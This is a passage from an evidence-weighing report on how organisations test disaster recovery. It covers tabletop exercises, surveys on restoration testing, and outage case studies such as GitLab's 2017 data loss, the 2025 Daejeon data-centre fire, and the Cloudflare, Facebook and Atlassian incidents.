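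But the workshops had put off several subjects, including communications, security, and command and control. The House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) later found serious failures in command and control. It blames "disjointed decision making" for prolonging the disaster and says that "because everybody was in charge, nobody was in charge". Discussions are good at exposing unclear authority, but the Pam workshops had not yet covered it. Nor had anyone trained or exercised with the resulting plan before Hurricane Katrina, which Beriwal told the senators was its "first test".

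Pam did not give false assurance. A Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Pam and other exercises had put officials "on notice" of what such a storm could do. The report also says that as Katrina approached, FEMA's own slides warned that it might be worse than Pam. Officials had been warned accurately, but their plan was still unfinished.

### Do exercises improve later performance?

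Most of the research on this question comes from health care. It often uses Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale for the effects of training. The levels are reaction (whether participants valued the training), learning (what they gained from it), behaviour (whether they later acted differently) and results (whether outcomes improved, such as fewer patients dying).

*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of full-scale exercises published between 2001 and 2021. Fifteen measured learning, but most of these checked whether organisations followed their protocols during the exercise, which doesn't show that they would do so in a later emergency. Seven measured participants' reactions, such as satisfaction. Only two compared participants before and after the exercise, and only one measured behaviour and results in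 a real incident.

Reviews that include tabletops reach similar conclusions. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies and found that health workers knew more and felt more confident after exercises, but that it was unclear whether the gains lasted or improved the response to real emergencies. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) still called the effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Of the 15 studies in their review, 13 evaluated particular exercises, and 12 of those relied at least partly on feedback from participants. Two surveyed people before and after, and one of these followed up at one and six months. The review sought advice on designing exercises, so its selection may not represent the whole field.

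Part of the difficulty is that disasters are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that there have been too few large health emergencies for researchers to work out statistically what makes a response succeed.

In March 2017 Manchester's health services held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack with 187 casualties at the airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them to the Arena bombing, and interviewed 21.

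The 36 respondents who had taken part in an exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But the two groups rated their own performance almost the same, and about nine in ten in each said their role had been clear. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise, said the same.

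The interviews give more reason to think that the exercises helped. One doctor had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and did so that night. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply that Socrates had exposed. Socrates had also given managers confidence in a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, which is partly why they used it while it was still in development.

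Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which overstates it. The respondents volunteered, judged themselves, and had not been assigned to the exercises at random. The survey could also have understated the benefit, since people who had missed the exercises worked alongside colleagues who had attended. The comparison between Elsa and Socrates is weaker still, because eight people attended both, and most respondents had hands-on roles while Elsa was mainly for commanders. The attack came within two months of the exercises, and one interviewee could not say whether the training would have worked as well after six months.

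Participants' opinions are a poor guide to whether an exercise has found the faults in a plan. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in national tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were "better prepared" afterwards. They may well have been, but the survey could not show whether their confidence was justified. Participants in the exercises covered by *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps.

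Realism appears to help people learn, though it needn't be expensive. In a review of 31 studies, *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) attribute learning to realistic equipment and timescales, and to enough time for participants to correct their mistakes. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that cheap simulations produce many of the same learning benefits as live exercises. Exercise Socrates used ETS.

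All of this concerns people more than machines. A hospital cannot easily tell how many lives an exercise saved. After a full restoration, however, Larkfield can check directly whether an order placed on its rebuilt website produces a packing slip, without having to infer the result from a survey.

### The case for tabletops

Tabletops take few resources, and the alternative is often no exercise at all. EDUCAUSE Review's *Chance Favors the Prepared*, written for universities, says that switching every primary system to its backup is usually impossible for most institutions. The Michigan team covered three disasters in two days without disturbing any users. A small company could hold a tabletop in an afternoon and repeat it whenever someone important leaves.

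Tabletops also cover decisions that no technical test involves, such as whether Larkfield should pay a ransom, who tells customers that their addresses may have leaked, and who can close the shop if the managing director is unreachable. During one tabletop at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the organisers announced that somebody would have to repair every affected Windows machine by hand. Participants suggested a drive-through repair service, and a web page with videos for employees who worked far away. Restoring a server from backup would never have raised the problem. The Michigan team could not have safely staged an attacker's takeover of its entire system, but it could talk through one and work out what would be left.

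A tabletop exercise is limited by what its participants know, although a good facilitator can widen that knowledge by inviting people from other departments and refusing to accept "we would restore from backup" as an answer. A tabletop succeeds if it produces a list of things to check, but it misleads when it replaces a restoration. According to Grance and colleagues' 2006 summary of the rules, US federal agencies had to conduct "exercises or tests" of their contingency plans at least once a year. Under that wording, an agency could comply by holding a discussion every year and never restoring anything.

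## How often organisations skip the test of full restoration

An agency that talks through its recovery plan once a year can truthfully report in a survey that it tests the plan annually. A company that retrieves one deleted file every January can give the same answer, and Larkfield could too if it rebuilt all four programs from bare machines every year. Surveys usually don't distinguish between these kinds of test. Their results therefore give a rough idea of how many organisations test nothing, but a much less reliable one of how many have ever attempted a full restoration.

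### What the surveys found

In August 2018, Spiceworks, an online network for IT workers, surveyed 762 of them in North America and Europe, as APMdigest reported. 451 Research (2020), a technology analyst firm, asked similar questions two years later.

The recent figures come from three surveys. Forrester's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026) presents a 2025 survey that the research firm ran with the trade publication *Disaster Recovery Journal*. Quest Software (2026) surveyed 650 IT and security leaders. Quest sells tools for recovering identity systems, which check who may log in. The backup company Keepit paid the media firm Foundry to survey 301 IT decision-makers in six countries in November and December 2025, and published the results in *New Survey Highlights Gap Between Perceived AI Readiness and Tested Disaster Recovery*.

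| Survey | What people answered about | Never | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiceworks, 2018 | Testing the recovery plan | 23% | |
| 451 Research, 2020 | Testing the recovery plan | 14%, and another 6% had no plan | 46% test yearly, 17% more than twice a year |
| Forrester, 2025 | Moving some or all programs to a second site and running them there at least once a year | 27% don't and don't intend to | 40% do, 33% intend to |
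| Quest, 2026 | Testing disaster recovery, in a survey about identity systems | 24% | 24% test every six months |
| Keepit, 2025 | Testing the recovery plan | | 32% test monthly |

Quest's 24% is almost the same as the Spiceworks figure from eight years earlier, but the two companies asked different people about different things, so the similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed.

The 14% to 24% of respondents in the Spiceworks, 451 Research and Quest surveys who said they never test their recovery plans have presumably never tested a full restoration either. If the answers are honest, that range is a minimum for the share of respondents' organisations that skip the full test. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since Forrester reports that many organisations test recovery only one component at a time. The University of Michigan team tested most of its plans each year by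 having one person think them through, and any of these surveys would have counted it as testing its plans.

### Problems with the numbers

Forrester's question is the most demanding of the five, because it concerns running real work at the second site, and it has the fewest answers. Of the 74 people who completed the survey, 33 answered it, and 13 of those said yes. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 56%. Counting the people who skipped the question widens the uncertainty further, since the share among all 74 would be 18% if none of them ran such a test and 73% if all of them did.

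The sample was also not random. Forrester recruited some respondents from its own clients and the journal's members, whom it calls "more sophisticated than the average", and it analysed only people whose organisations had a recovery programme. Both choices probably make the results look better than they would for the average organisation. On the other hand, 27% of those who answered a related question had no second site and no plans for one, and some of them may rely on restoring from backup and never have a reason to fail over.

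The question also covers "some or all" programs, so a bank that moves one minor program each year gives the same answer as a bank that moves all of them. Like Larkfield's quarterly failovers, that answer provides no information about restoration.

The headline of Quest's announcement is about recovery of identity systems, but the text below it is about disaster recovery plans in general. A company that restores its database every quarter but has never rebuilt its login server could reasonably have answered either way. The safest reading is that 24% never test the recovery of their identity systems.

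Keepit announced that 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), while only 32% tested their plans every month. These figures measure different things. A month is also a very short interval, so the other 68% would include a company that carefully rebuilds everything twice a year as well as one that has never restored a file. The confidence figure is odd too, since 52% of the same respondents had doubts about whether their plans covered AI agents. At least 46% must have expressed both confidence and doubt, perhaps because "confident" included people who were only fairly confident.

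The likely biases would also distort the figures in opposite directions. People describing their own work tend to make it sound better than it is, which would exaggerate how much testing goes on. Companies that sell backup or recovery tools gain from alarming results and choose which results go in the headline. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

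A reasonable guess is that about a fifth of organisations never test recovery in any form and most of the rest have never rebuilt a complete service. None of the five surveys counted full restorations, so the second part of that guess is based on Forrester's remark about component tests and on examples like Michigan's.

### What backup customers actually restored

Keepit also has better data than its survey, because it can see what its customers do with their backups. It analysed that activity for the whole of 2025. According to Euro Security's *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery* (2026), nine in ten companies had carried out a bulk restore, which brings back a large amount of data at once. That is far better than expected from the surveys. However, 90% of all recoveries were downloads of individual files.

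These customers use Keepit to back up data in software that another company runs for them, such as Microsoft 365. When they restore ten thousand mailboxes, Microsoft's servers are already running, the network works and staff can log in, so nobody has to find a bare machine. A bulk restore is a much better test than retrieving one file, but it leaves out most of what Larkfield would have to do after a fire. Keepit's customers also already pay for backup.

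In the data, customers restored identity systems only a quarter as often as productivity systems such as email and shared documents. Campus Technology's *Survey* quotes Keepit's explanation that for every four companies that test their productivity systems in a year, only one tests its identity system. Larkfield's Sunday drill had the same gap, since it left out the login server.

However, some restores are real recoveries rather than tests. Employees often delete emails and documents by mistake but rarely delete the list of user accounts, so part of the fourfold difference may reflect how often people need each kind of restore. The comparison would be stronger if Keepit had separated planned tests from real recoveries.

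Keepit also found no rise in restores after widely reported events, including the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, and the Microsoft outages of October 2025. These events apparently didn't prompt customers who had lost nothing to test whether they could restore their data.

### Untested backups and absent ones

Loading a backup shows if it is unreadable, as Larkfield's engineer found, but may not show if it is incomplete. If the nightly copying had never included the folder of seed photographs, everything in the backup would still load correctly. Somebody would have to open the restored shop and notice that the pictures were missing, or compare a list of what the company stores with a list of what it copies. That comparison takes an afternoon and requires no restoration.

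A backup stored in the wrong place is harder to catch. If Larkfield kept its only copies on a shelf in the back room, they could pass every restoration test and still be destroyed in the same fire as the servers. A drill would expose the mistake only if the staff had to work without anything from that room.

An untested backup may be perfectly good or may turn out to be absent, because "untested" describes what people know about the backup, not its actual condition.

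### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website that stores software projects for programmers. In 2017 it kept the site's main database on one server and a standby copy on another. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is an unusually frank account of how the company lost some of that data.

On the evening of 31 January, the load on the database rose sharply. Spam contributed, as did a background job that was deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The standby fell so far behind that it could no longer catch up, and engineers had to empty it and copy the whole database across again. The copying program printed nothing while it waited for the main server to start sending. This was normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention it and the engineers on duty didn't know.

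At about 23:30 one of the engineers decided to clear out the standby server's files and try again, and ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted around 300 gigabytes. GitLab (2017) reported that day that only about 4.5 gigabytes remained.

The engineers went looking for a backup. GitLab had several arrangements that might have supplied one:

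| Arrangement | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| A daily export of the database to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage was empty. |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks in Microsoft's cloud | Nobody had switched these on for the database servers. |
| The standby database | An engineer had already emptied it in order to repair it. |
| A daily snapshot that supplied data to a test copy of the site | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old. |
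| An extra snapshot of the same kind | It worked, and was six hours old. |

GitLab did not test its daily database exports, and they turned out to be missing. The database ran on version 9.6 of its software, but the export program was version 9.2 and stopped with an error every time. The system sent emails reporting the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a signature proving who had sent them. Anyone who had tried to restore an export would have discovered the problem in minutes, even without a realistic drill. GitLab says nobody tried because "there was no ownership", so nobody was responsible for testing.

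The disk snapshots were simply absent. Staff knew that these were off for the database servers, and had left them off partly because they assumed that the other backups were enough. One backup that nobody had checked had thus persuaded the company to do without another. (They also disliked the disk snapshots for being slow. One had taken over a week to restore.)

GitLab restored the site from the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had happened to make it by hand that afternoon to get fresh data for a database experiment. Without it, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of changes. GitLab says these snapshots were never really meant for disaster recovery. But a program loaded one into the test copy of the site every day, so staff who used that copy would have had a chance to notice if the process broke. This may help explain why the snapshots worked when the official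 backup didn't.

That daily routine had only moved data from the real site to the test copy. Moving data back took around 18 hours, because GitLab had put the test copy on cheap, slow disks. The routine also removed webhooks, the settings that let a project notify other programs when something changes, and the engineers had to recover those separately. A single timed restoration would probably have revealed both problems.

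GitLab.com was back online at about 18:00 the next day. It had permanently lost changes from the six hours before the deletion, affecting an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The programmers' code was safe because GitLab stored it elsewhere. The company began taking snapshots every hour and showing the state of its backups on a public web page. It also planned to test restoration automatically and assign an owner for the safety of its data.

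### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for much of the government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a server room on the fifth floor of its data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement because a 2022 fire at a private data centre had shown the danger of keeping them near servers.

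The fire destroyed one server room, but staff shut down everything in the building overnight, which stopped all 709 government systems there. According to the chronology in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, firefighters put the fire out at 18:00 the next day and staff began restarting systems 26 hours later. By 14 November they had restored 693. The other 16 had to move to a data centre in Daegu, and the last of them returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

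The worst loss was the G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working documents. It held 858 terabytes, and there was no copy anywhere else. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there. The data centre had left the G-Drive out of its backups because the files were too bulky, so a restoration test of the existing backups could have passed even though the G-Drive was missing. A list of systems without an outside copy would have shown the danger.

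Other systems appeared to be better protected. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported soon after the fire that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, all but the G-Drive. A year later, state auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and their backups in the same server room, according to 김 (2026) in the Korean business newspaper article *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*. A count of backups would include these systems, although a single fire could destroy both copies.

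The same audit found that only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and that staff used only seven of those in the recovery. The South Korean government uses that term for duplicate equipment or continuously copied data at another site, ready to take over or speed up a rebuild, and doesn't count ordinary backups. Many systems were in undamaged rooms and may have needed only power and cooling, so seven out of 54 isn't a success rate. But according to The Asia Business Daily, none of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers elsewhere. For those, the government had to buy new equipment before staff could load backup data onto it by hand. The cabinet approved the main emergency budget, including 130 billion won for computers, on 21 October, nearly four weeks after the fire.

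Staff also had no agreed order of work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), another account of the audit, says that the data centre's 2025 manual set no target recovery times for different levels of system. Staff therefore started with the most badly damaged rooms, regardless of which systems were in them. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to recover, and 10 of those took more than four.

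Even a tabletop exercise could have exposed this, though probably not how long it takes to rebuild dozens of systems by hand. The lack of equipment and of a second site, which no drill could have supplied, seems to have caused as much trouble as the lack of practice. One agency had asked in March 2024 for a recovery system for one of its most important services, but the data centre refused a month later because the government had not settled its policy.

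The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, about $260 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The data centre's estimate was 59.7 billion won. The higher figure includes social costs that are hard to price, such as lost working time and public inconvenience.

### What South Korea counted afterwards

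The fire led the government to count which of its systems had a recovery system. In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee placed 133 public-sector systems, including the register of residents, in its most critical class, which it wants restored within an hour of a disaster. Only 24 of them already had a recovery system or would get one that year. This count is better evidence than a survey of volunteers, though it covers equipment, not rehearsals.

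It also announced that every public body with a disaster recovery system must hold a realistic drill at least once a year. Its model is the state nuclear power company, which cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning and then recovers from the outage. This is a far stronger requirement than an annual "exercise or test", but it applies only to bodies that have built a recovery system. Bodies that rely on backups alone don't have to rehearse a rebuild, even though theirs would take the longest.

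*'국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축* (김, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 important police systems still had no separate recovery system in October 2026, a year after the fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service. For several of them, including the one that tracks firearms and explosives, the police gave no fixed completion date and said it depended on when they could secure the budget.

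## Partial drills that leave out the hardest dependency

An organisation that rehearses recovery can still leave out the most important part, as Larkfield did with its login server. Much larger companies have made similar mistakes. The components that everything else needs are often so reliable that people forget about them, or so important that nobody wants to switch them off.

### Hidden and circular dependencies

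Suppose Larkfield's login server keeps its list of accounts in the main database, and the database won't start until the login server has checked the engineer's password. Engineers call this a circular dependency. It does no harm when only one of the two fails. If the database crashes, the login server still has the accounts in memory, so the engineer can log in and restart the database. If the login server crashes, it reads the accounts from the running database as it restarts. But if a power cut stops both, the engineer can't start either one. Circular dependencies matter most in a cold start, when staff have to restart everything from nothing.

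Suppose the engineer tests recovery by stopping and restarting one program at a time. All four restarts succeed, yet Larkfield could not recover from a power cut. Stopping the programs in every combination would expose the problem, but while that takes 15 tests with four programs, it takes more than a billion with 30.

Removing components one at a time also misses faults that spare equipment conceals. If the shop can fetch its prices from either of two servers, switching off each in turn changes nothing, and nobody learns that the shop crashes when both are off. Many programs keep a cache, a temporary copy of data they have recently used. If the cache lasts a day, a one-hour test will pass even if the program would fail once the cache expired. The drill also misses any component that isn't on the list of things to remove.

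Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, describes a tool called BellJar that approaches the problem from the other end. Its engineers ask what a service needs in order to start on empty machines. A test has four steps:

1. BellJar supplies virtual machines and blocks all their network traffic, so that nothing beyond the basic operating system works.
2. The team that owns the service lists the few outside systems that its recovery may use, and BellJar unblocks only those.
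3. BellJar runs the team's written recovery procedure.
4. It checks whether the service is healthy, and the test passes or fails.

A service doesn't start if a dependency the team has forgotten is missing. When engineers remove components one at a time, that dependency keeps running, so the test passes.

The tests revealed dependencies that service owners had not known about. A routine upgrade of a programming language had made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. Someone had added permission checks that stopped emergency tools from working without Meta's web front end. Engineers also often forgot that they were using DNS, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Because such dependencies keep appearing, teams can run their BellJar tests on every new version of their software.

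A passing BellJar result holds only if everything on the team's list of dependencies is available. If the login team lists the database and the database team lists the login server, both tests pass, even though neither service could start after a power cut. Meta therefore combines the teams' lists into one map and checks it for circular dependencies.

Even this has not caught everything. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe an incident in a Meta data centre involving the scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs. The scheduler needed a small data store to work, but had by mistake come to manage that store as well. A faulty update then made it stop programs that should have kept running, including the store, so the scheduler failed too. Engineers couldn't undo the update in the usual way because that required the scheduler. Instead,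 they started a temporary copy by hand, using an emergency tool that Meta had built and tested in advance. Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) credits BellJar with removing "most, if not all" of these risks before they reach live systems, and describes a separate recovery kit for any that remain.

### Cloudflare's third data centre

Cloudflare carries and filters internet traffic for other companies' websites. Customers change their settings through its control plane, which is mainly a website called the dashboard and a programming interface (API) that lets their own software make the same changes. When the control plane is down, traffic keeps flowing but customers can't change how Cloudflare handles it.

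The company had lost a whole site before, in April 2020, when a technician removing old equipment from one of its two core data centres also unplugged the cables that connected the site to its other data centres. According to Cloudflare (2020), the dashboard and API were down for more than four hours. Every 20 minutes staff reconsidered moving them to the recovery site, but earlier tests had shown that moving back would be very complex, and they waited for technicians to reconnect the cables.

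By 2023 Cloudflare's control plane ran mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. The most important services belonged to a "high availability cluster" spread across all three, which Cloudflare expected to keep working if any one site failed. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, lists the tests behind that expectation in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (2023). Engineers had taken each of the two smaller sites offline, and then both together. They had also taken the cluster's machines in the largest site, PDX-04, offline, but had never cut off the whole site.

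That building also housed Kafka, which passes streams of log messages between programs, and ClickHouse, a database for analysing them. Both ran outside the cluster, but some services inside it depended on them. When engineers switched off only the cluster's machines in PDX-04, Kafka and ClickHouse kept running, so nobody saw how much those services needed them. Every test left both systems running, so by the formula for partial tests, testing more often would have added almost nothing.

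On 2 November 2023 the local electricity company cut one of the power feeds into PDX-04 for unplanned maintenance. Flexential, which runs the building, started its generators but did not tell Cloudflare. Nearly three hours later, an electrical fault shut down the remaining feed and all ten generators. The backup batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but they began failing after four. Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that the building's door-access system had no battery power, which made it harder to restart the generators. They also said the only technician on the night shift had been in the job for a week.

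Most of the cluster kept running at the other two sites, as Cloudflare had planned. Services that relied on Kafka or ClickHouse failed, as did some newer products not yet in the cluster. Power began to return after about an hour, but Cloudflare's circuit breakers were faulty and Flexential didn't have enough replacements. Two hours into the outage, Prince's team decided to move the failed services to recovery sites in Europe. Requests that had been failing then overwhelmed the restored services until engineers limited the rate. The services they had managed to move were stable a little over six hours after the outage began.

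Restarting PDX-04 took longer. Nobody knew what state the machines were in, so the engineers rebuilt the site from scratch. They spent three hours rebuilding the servers that hold the settings for all the others. Each remaining server took between ten minutes and two hours, and some had to wait for others to finish. Cloudflare restored the last services about 41 hours after the outage began.

*Cloudflare Outage*, an outside commentary from Data Center Frontier, argues that disconnecting the whole site in a test would have exposed these problems. The test probably would have exposed the dependence on Kafka and ClickHouse, but it would have revealed much less about the cold start, because machines that lose only their network connection keep running.

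### A full test and a second power cut

Cloudflare moved all non-critical engineering work to reliability, and in February 2024 it tested losing the whole site. On 26 March the same building, which Cloudflare now called PDX01, lost power again, this time apparently because circuit breakers had the wrong settings. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) compares the two outages.

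| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most complete earlier test of the site | The cluster's machines only | The whole site |
| Dashboard and API | Down for at least six hours | Back in seven minutes |
| How they recovered | Staff moved services to Europe | Automatic failover, mostly within Portland |
| Cold start of the site | "Roughly 72 hours" | Roughly 10 hours |
| Analytics | Partly down until the end of the outage | Back later the same day |

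In November, 14 products and features, including the dashboard and API, lost their control plane for six hours or more, but in March all of them were running within minutes.

The February test may not explain the better outcome in March, because Cloudflare had also made many other changes. It had rearranged its configuration databases so that they could move between sites automatically, and more than 100 of them did so in March. Engineers tested this work every week. It had taken over a year, so it must have begun before the first outage. The company had also installed enough spare capacity for the remaining two sites to take over the third's work. Without these changes, a full cut test would presumably have failed.

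The February test most clearly helped Logpush, the service that sends customers their logs. Engineers found a flaw in the Portland version, which customers hadn't noticed because a copy in Amsterdam took over. They had fixed it by the real outage in March, and Logpush kept working from Portland. Staff also learned from the test what to expect from the other services, and the outage showed that they were largely right, though a few services still needed manual help.

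The shorter cold start is weaker evidence for drills. Prince and colleagues describe the February test as a test of failover and don't mention a cold start, but the engineers had done a real one in November. The 72-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Prince's earlier account, in which the last services returned about 30 hours after Flexential confirmed clean power. Those 30 hours included a night when most of the team slept. The cold start probably got faster, but perhaps by a factor of three rather than seven.

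Analytics still depended on the site in March because Cloudflare hadn't finished building the replacement. That part of its recovery remained weak, but the company had no false assurance about it because it knew of the dependency and expected the failure.

### The outages of late 2025

Cloudflare failed again on 18 November 2025, for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December, when 28% of the applications behind its network lost service for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both outages began with a faulty configuration change that reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. Neither involved losing a site, so cutting off a data centre would not have revealed the danger. The outages therefore don't count against the 2024 test, but they show how little it could establish about reliability in general.

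Circular dependencies did slow the repairs. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, and during the outages its security systems kept some engineers out of the tools they needed. Customers had a similar problem in November. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings unless they had an API token.

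Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of May 2026 describes the remedy. Engineers built backup ways to access 18 important services, and on 7 April more than 200 staff practised using them. The drill covered the loss of the engineers' usual tools, which a data-centre test would probably have left out because engineers normally keep those tools while they switch off a site.

### The shared network: Facebook, 2021

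For years before its outage of 4 October 2021, Facebook ran drills called storms, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. But according to Facebook (2021), no storm had simulated losing the backbone, the company's private network linking all its data centres.

During routine maintenance, an engineer entered a command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's backbone. It disconnected every link, and a bug in the program that should have blocked such commands let it through. Facebook's DNS servers, which were in smaller buildings, could no longer reach the data centres. They treated this as a sign of a bad connection and, as designed, stopped announcing their addresses to the internet. The servers were still working, but nobody could reach them to look up Facebook's address.

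The engineers now had to repair the network without it. They couldn't reach the data centres remotely, even through their separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where security measures delayed them. @Scale (2023), a Meta site for engineers who run very large systems, reports that the outage lasted six hours.

The storm drills were still useful. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems or crashed services again. The engineers had practised increasing the load gradually, and they brought the services back without another major failure. But they couldn't begin this rehearsed part of the recovery until somebody had restored the backbone.

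Meta has since tested sudden power loss as well. A separate @Scale (2023) article describes a test called Power Storm, which began in a small region. Recovery starts with the programs that control the region, followed by the services that handle data and finally users' traffic. This is a harder test than disconnecting a region whose machines stay on. But if the backbone and the other regions are still running, it doesn't show whether engineers could recover from another outage like the one in 2021.

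### Links between sites: DBS and Citibank, 2023

A company can also have a working standby site but be unable to reach it properly. On the afternoon of 14 October 2023, the cooling failed in a Singapore data centre that hosted systems for the banks DBS and Citibank. The machines overheated and shut down. Both banks started to move their services to backup data centres, but neither could recover fully because DBS had a network misconfiguration and Citibank had connectivity problems.

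Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023) reproduces a minister's account of the outage. Citibank's services began to return at 7:05 p.m. and DBS's at 8:21 p.m., but neither bank recovered fully until the early hours of the next day. Customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions. Both banks had tested recovery at their backup data centres every year, as the central bank's rules required, but the tests had not revealed the faults that delayed recovery.

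The minister did not explain why, and the public account fits two explanations. If the banks had tested only some of their systems, or prepared the network connections beforehand, the drills were partial or scripted. If someone misconfigured DBS's network after the last annual test, the test may have been sound when the bank ran it.

DBS had other warnings. A review by the consulting firm Accenture, which DBS (2023) says was complete in August, had already found weaknesses in "system resilience", among other areas. The review began as an investigation of outages in March and May, so it probably didn't identify this fault. But unlike the annual tests, it gave the bank a reason to doubt its recovery arrangements.

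Links between sites can also spread a fault. At a briefing, DBS chief executive Piyush Gupta said the bank ran applications in several data centres at once so that one could take over from another (DBS, 2023). Because the connecting systems copied data between the centres, a single bug could affect them all. A drill that shuts down one data centre would not reveal this weakness, because the others keep working. Gupta said the bank was building more standby systems and other recovery arrangements for its critical applications.

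### Scale: Atlassian, 2022

Atlassian sells software that teams use to track work and share documents. It keeps each customer's products in one or more "sites". In April 2022 an Atlassian team wanted to delete an old application from customers' sites, but gave the engineers the identifiers of the sites instead of the application's. The deletion program accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning. In 23 minutes it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

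Atlassian regularly practised failover between data centres, tested its backups, and often restored data that individual customers had deleted by mistake. But it had no process for restoring hundreds of sites at once. Its databases mix the data of many customers (Atlassian, 2022). It could have restored everyone to a new environment, but restoring only the missing customers meant extracting their data piece by piece while everyone else carried on working.

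Restoring one item successfully is a poor guide to how long hundreds will take. If Larkfield's engineer can restore a price list in ten minutes, 900 price lists would take 150 hours unless somebody automates the work. Atlassian's task was much more complicated. Its original method had about 70 steps, with "often unforeseen dependencies" between them, and took about 48 hours for each batch of sites. Restoring everyone this way would have taken three weeks.

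Restoration was difficult partly because each restored site received a new identifier, so engineers had to replace the old one throughout the customer's data. After four days they proposed a method that reused the old identifiers and removed more than half of the steps, but they still had to test it and rewrite much of their automation. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

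The deletion had also removed contact details that Atlassian needed to tell customers what had happened. Customers couldn't easily contact Atlassian either, because its support form required the address of a working site. A rehearsal with one cooperative customer would probably have missed this, since staff would already know whom to call.

Atlassian lost no more than five minutes of any customer's data, well within the hour its recovery point objective allowed, but it missed its recovery time objective. Its backup tests had given it good reason to expect that the data would survive, but not that customers would get it back in time.

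### Choice or ignorance

Before each outage, staff could have known some of what their drills left out, while other gaps were much harder to see.

| Company | Condition missing from the drills | What apparently surprised the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Loss of the whole of PDX-04 | How much some services needed Kafka and ClickHouse |
| Facebook | Loss of the backbone | How many obstacles stood between engineers and the repair |
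| DBS and Citibank | Not public | The misconfiguration and the connectivity problems |
| Atlassian | Restoring hundreds of sites at once | Dependencies between the steps, and the loss of contact details |

Anyone with a list of Cloudflare's tests could have seen that it had never cut off PDX-04. Cutting off the building would have revealed the Kafka dependency even if nobody knew about it. Not knowing about the dependency explains why Cloudflare had not fixed it, but is a poor explanation for the missing test. Prince gives no reason for leaving the test out. Engineers may have avoided it because they knew a full cut would interrupt analytics and some newer products, which all depended on the site.

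Hindsight makes these gaps look more obvious than they were. Every company has thousands of untested conditions and can't test them all, so a reasonable priority is to test the failures its recovery plan is meant to handle. Cloudflare designed its cluster to survive the loss of any one of three sites, so it needed only three whole-site tests and had run two. Facebook's omission seems easier to excuse, because losing every link in a global network at once is more unusual than a power failure in one building.

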